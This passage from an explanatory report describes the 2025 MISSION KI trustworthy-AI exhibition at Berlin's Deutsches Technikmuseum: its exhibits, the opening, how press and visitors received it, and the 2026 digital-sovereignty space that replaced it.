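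Hesse also reports a survey of 1,009 people for the TÜV association, in which 55 per cent said they would most trust independent testing organisations to check the safety of AI, and only 6 per cent said manufacturers. The association has an interest in that result because its members sell independent testing, but the gap is very wide. From 2027, the owner of a product recommender should be able to choose between rating it themselves under the MISSION KI standard and paying a TÜV organisation for the AI Core Check. If customers are that sceptical of manufacturers, the self-assessment will be harder to advertise than the Core Check.

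## The Berlin centre's public exhibition and what replaced it

The Berlin centre was a single room of exhibits in Hall 6 of the Deutsches Technikmuseum's Ladestraße site. The room was painted or lit in purple and yellow. Visitors could enter directly from the outdoor area or through the museum's other Ladestraße exhibitions, according to the museum's *A Guest in Our Museum*. The centre was free, opened every day except Monday, and catered for German and English speakers.

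From the beginning of February 2025, visitors could also book guided tours, talks and workshops. The tours were free, and Zylla recommended the exhibition to school classes, older people and families with children aged 12 and over. Wolfenstein's article on the opening describes plans for discussions open to all ages and for school workshops where pupils and teachers could explore the ethical problems of AI and its effects on society.

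### What visitors could try

No single source lists all eight exhibits at the opening, but together they describe seven: a skin scan, a face-replacement system, a warehouse robot, a mixed-reality tour of the body, an image-recognition contest, a conversation with a language model and a demonstration about posture at work. The eighth may have been the speech-to-text system that visitBerlin mentions, unless that was part of the conversation with the language model.

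The skin scan used SkinDoc, an app from DFKI, whose test cases in Kaiserslautern also included skin cancer detection. Visitors placed an arm under a smartphone held above a table, and the phone photographed a mole and analysed the picture. DFKI's announcement on the science news service idw describes the app as a tool for teledermatology, in which doctors assess skin from a distance. The AI gives a first assessment and explains it, and a doctor makes the final diagnosis. The exhibit was meant to show that AI can support dermatologists, but unless a doctor was present, visitors could try only the first step and could easily have left thinking that the app makes the diagnosis.

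The company brighter AI showed software that replaces the faces in a video with artificial ones in real time. Carmakers, for example, need recordings of real streets to develop self-driving vehicles, but the people in those recordings have usually not agreed to appear. Unlike blurring, replacing a face leaves something that still looks like a face, so software can learn from it. The exhibit showed visitors that a company can often collect useful data without keeping everyone's identity. The protection is only partial, because a friend might still recognise someone from their clothes or the way they walk.

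The robot was evoBOT, a two-armed machine from Fraunhofer. Visitors steered it with a PlayStation controller and tried to put a parcel on a shelf. heise online calls the set-up an "AI twin", whose tasks a real warehouse robot would then take over. The museum presented the exhibit as an example of robots that find their own way around a warehouse. But visitors who steer a robot by hand learn how hard it is to move a parcel, and not much about how well the robot would manage alone.

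Visitors wearing mixed-reality glasses could travel through a three-dimensional model of a brain and out to the eye. The museum wanted them to see how AI improves medical treatment, while visitBerlin describes the technology as a simulation for education and training. Neither explains what the AI did. A brain model can impress and teach people without using AI, so this exhibit probably taught visitors more about anatomy than about AI.

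In the image-recognition contest, visitors competed against an AI. The museum doesn't give the rules, but a contest can show visitors which pictures the machine gets wrong and they get right, which a demonstration can't. Rausgegangen's *Our guest*, an event listing in the organiser's words, mentions a different challenge, in which visitors tested whether they could tell AI-generated content from human work. This may have been the eighth exhibit or a second part of the contest. Spotting AI-generated content is arguably the most useful skill on offer, although what visitors learned in early 2025 will have dated quickly as the technology improved.

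### Trust through experience

Wissing, who opened the exhibition, wanted citizens to "experience how AI improves their lives". He called trust in modern technologies central and hoped the exhibition would dispel people's reservations and convince them of AI's practical advantages. His reason was largely economic. He said Germany would not be competitive without AI and had to use it widely in medicine, administration and logistics.

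This aim was narrower than the one in the 2023 plan, which was to create a place where people could discuss the limits of AI as well as try it. The exhibition still covered how AI works, ethical standards and quality assurance, and the opening article lists three problems that the centre wanted to discuss openly: how to detect and reduce bias, how to protect personal data, and how to make an AI's decisions understandable. All three also appear in MISSION KI's quality standard.

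It is less clear how visitors learned about quality assurance. None of the descriptions mentions an exhibit where they could test an AI system or read a test report, so display panels and guides probably covered the subject. MISSION KI had already launched an early version of its standard in October 2024, according to acatech's annual report for that year, so the exhibition could, for example, have let visitors rate one of the exhibits by that standard.

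An exercise like this would have helped with the main weakness of building trust through experience. Trying a system once reveals very little about whether it deserves trust. If SkinDoc tells a visitor that a mole is harmless, the visitor cannot know whether that is right, and even a correct answer would not show how often the app misses a cancer. Only tests on many patients with known diagnoses could show that. A visitor who understood this might well trust some AI products less after the exhibition, which would be a good result for a centre devoted to trustworthy AI, though not quite the one Wissing described.

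People who have never used a technology find it hard to ask sensible questions about it. A free exhibition in a popular museum can reach people who would never attend a workshop on the AI Act. Joachim Breuninger, the museum's director, thought it was the ideal place because it connects the history of technology with its future.

The exhibition also promoted German industry. All the applications that heise's reporter saw came from Germany. The exhibition opened while the Chinese company DeepSeek was in the news for models that reportedly matched the large American ones at a much lower cost, and the shares of some companies that had profited from AI were falling sharply. Wissing took this as evidence that size is not everything, and predicted worldwide demand for trustworthy AI from Europe.

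### What happened at the opening

heise's reporter tried the skin scan and learned that SkinDoc could support dermatologists and that its developers had trained it on a huge collection of images. There was no information about where the photographs of the reporter's own arm went. "Maybe you just have to trust it," the reporter concluded.

The photographs may never have left the phone, or the app may have deleted them straight away, and the organisers could easily have put either fact on a sign. DFKI promoted SkinDoc as safe and transparent, but by transparency it seems to have meant that the app explains its assessment of a mole, which does not tell a visitor who will keep the picture. Data protection was one of the three problems the centre wanted to discuss, so the missing sign was a rather embarrassing oversight, although the organisers may have corrected it after the opening.

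The robot demonstration also went badly. Wissing struggled to get the parcel onto the shelf with the controller and complained that the controls reacted too fast. heise's reporter remarked that AI is supposed to make everything easier and better. The joke is fair, but it is weak evidence about the robot, because Wissing was new to the controls and was using them in front of the press. If anything, this was one of the more honest moments of the day, since visitors to technology exhibitions rarely see a machine fail.

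The mixed-reality tour was more successful. Wissing, wearing the glasses, said he was inside a giant eye, and the reporter highly recommended the tour. Zylla's city guide was more positive about the exhibition as a whole and described it as approachable and fascinating.

These two articles are most of the public evidence of how visitors received the exhibition. MISSION KI and the museum do not appear to have published a reply to heise, an evaluation, a visitor survey, a record of the school workshops, or any visitor or staff figures. The museum's ticket sales would not give a reliable visitor count, because people could enter the exhibition without paying. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the exhibition made anyone trust AI more, let alone whether it helped them judge which AI to trust.

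### Did companies get advice in Berlin?

Zylla's report that companies could get advice in Berlin is probably a mix-up with Kaiserslautern. DFKI describes individual consulting only at the Kaiserslautern centre, and the museum lists tours, talks and workshops that visitors could book in Berlin, but no consulting.

The Berlin centre did offer businesses the DFKI workshop for managers in February 2025, which ended with snacks, drinks and time for open questions. A founder could have asked the researchers about a product there, but an informal conversation like that is not a consulting service. Staff in Berlin may have referred companies to their colleagues in Kaiserslautern, which would make Zylla's sentence roughly true.

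### From trustworthy AI to digital sovereignty

The exhibition most likely closed on Sunday 21 December 2025, the date on the museum's page. Zylla gives 31 December, and other announcements give only the end of the year. The museum is the better source because it had to admit visitors, and the Sunday before Christmas is a natural last day for an exhibition that was closed on Mondays. DFKI had announced that SkinDoc would be on display "permanently", but the whole exhibition lasted 47 weeks.

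Its successor, the "Digital Sovereignty" experience space, opened about six months later. The Deutsches Technikmuseum's *Featured* lists its dates as 1 July to 31 December 2026. As before, entry is free and from the same outdoor area, and the room is closed on Mondays. It is probably the same room, and the organisers may have kept some of the furniture, since a photograph shows purple platforms and display units.

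Digital sovereignty means being able to use data and digital technology on one's own terms, without depending too heavily on foreign suppliers. acatech's annual report gives the example of a company that stores its data with a large American cloud provider. The company may find it technically very difficult to leave, and political changes in the United States could affect services it needs every day. The new exhibition applies the idea of digital sovereignty to mobility and logistics. One exhibit shows how infrastructure for exchanging data can support new transport services, which is close to MISSION KI's work on data spaces. The old exhibition had largely left out that work.

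The change of subject fits the change of funder. A ministry responsible for both digital affairs and transport funded MISSION KI. The government that took office in May 2025 gave digital affairs to a separate ministry, and the remaining transport ministry funds the new space through an initiative called MobilitätDigital. The acatech Foundation, which runs MobilitätDigital, is legally separate from the academy. In October 2024, the academy decided to move its practical projects to the foundation and concentrate on independent advice to government and the public.

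Several of the old exhibits seem to have survived the move:

| Exhibit in 2025 | Closest match in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Image-recognition contest against an AI | The same contest, apparently unchanged |
| AI for better posture at work | An exhibit on the same subject |
| brighter AI's face replacement | An exhibit on protecting privacy in public spaces |
| Conversation with a language model | Two AI-generated avatars that explain digital sovereignty |
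| Mixed-reality tour of the body | A traffic accident seen from several perspectives through VR headsets |
| SkinDoc skin scan | None mentioned |
| evoBOT warehouse robot | None mentioned |

The first two exhibits are almost certainly the old ones. The privacy exhibit is probably brighter AI's, although the museum no longer names the company. The avatars and the traffic accident are new content, perhaps on old equipment. SkinDoc is gone, which makes sense because a skin scan has nothing to do with transport. evoBOT is also gone, which is more surprising in an exhibition about logistics, and the museum doesn't explain why. The exhibition also includes an application that helps people find accessible places and check how easily they can reach them, which seems to have had no counterpart in 2025.

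The exhibit on posture at work has no obvious connection with digital sovereignty or mobility, so the organisers probably kept it because they already had it. The description of the new space no longer mentions quality assurance. The museum promises an approach to data and AI that is open, innovative and "values-based", but does not mention testing or standards. It still advertises events, but no longer the offers for school classes that it advertised in 2025.

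The museum's page on the new space still contains a paragraph about the old one. Under a heading about sovereign digital applications, there is an invitation to visit the MISSION KI Innovation and Quality Centre "until the end of the year 2025". Someone almost certainly forgot to replace this text, so it doesn't mean the quality centre is still open.
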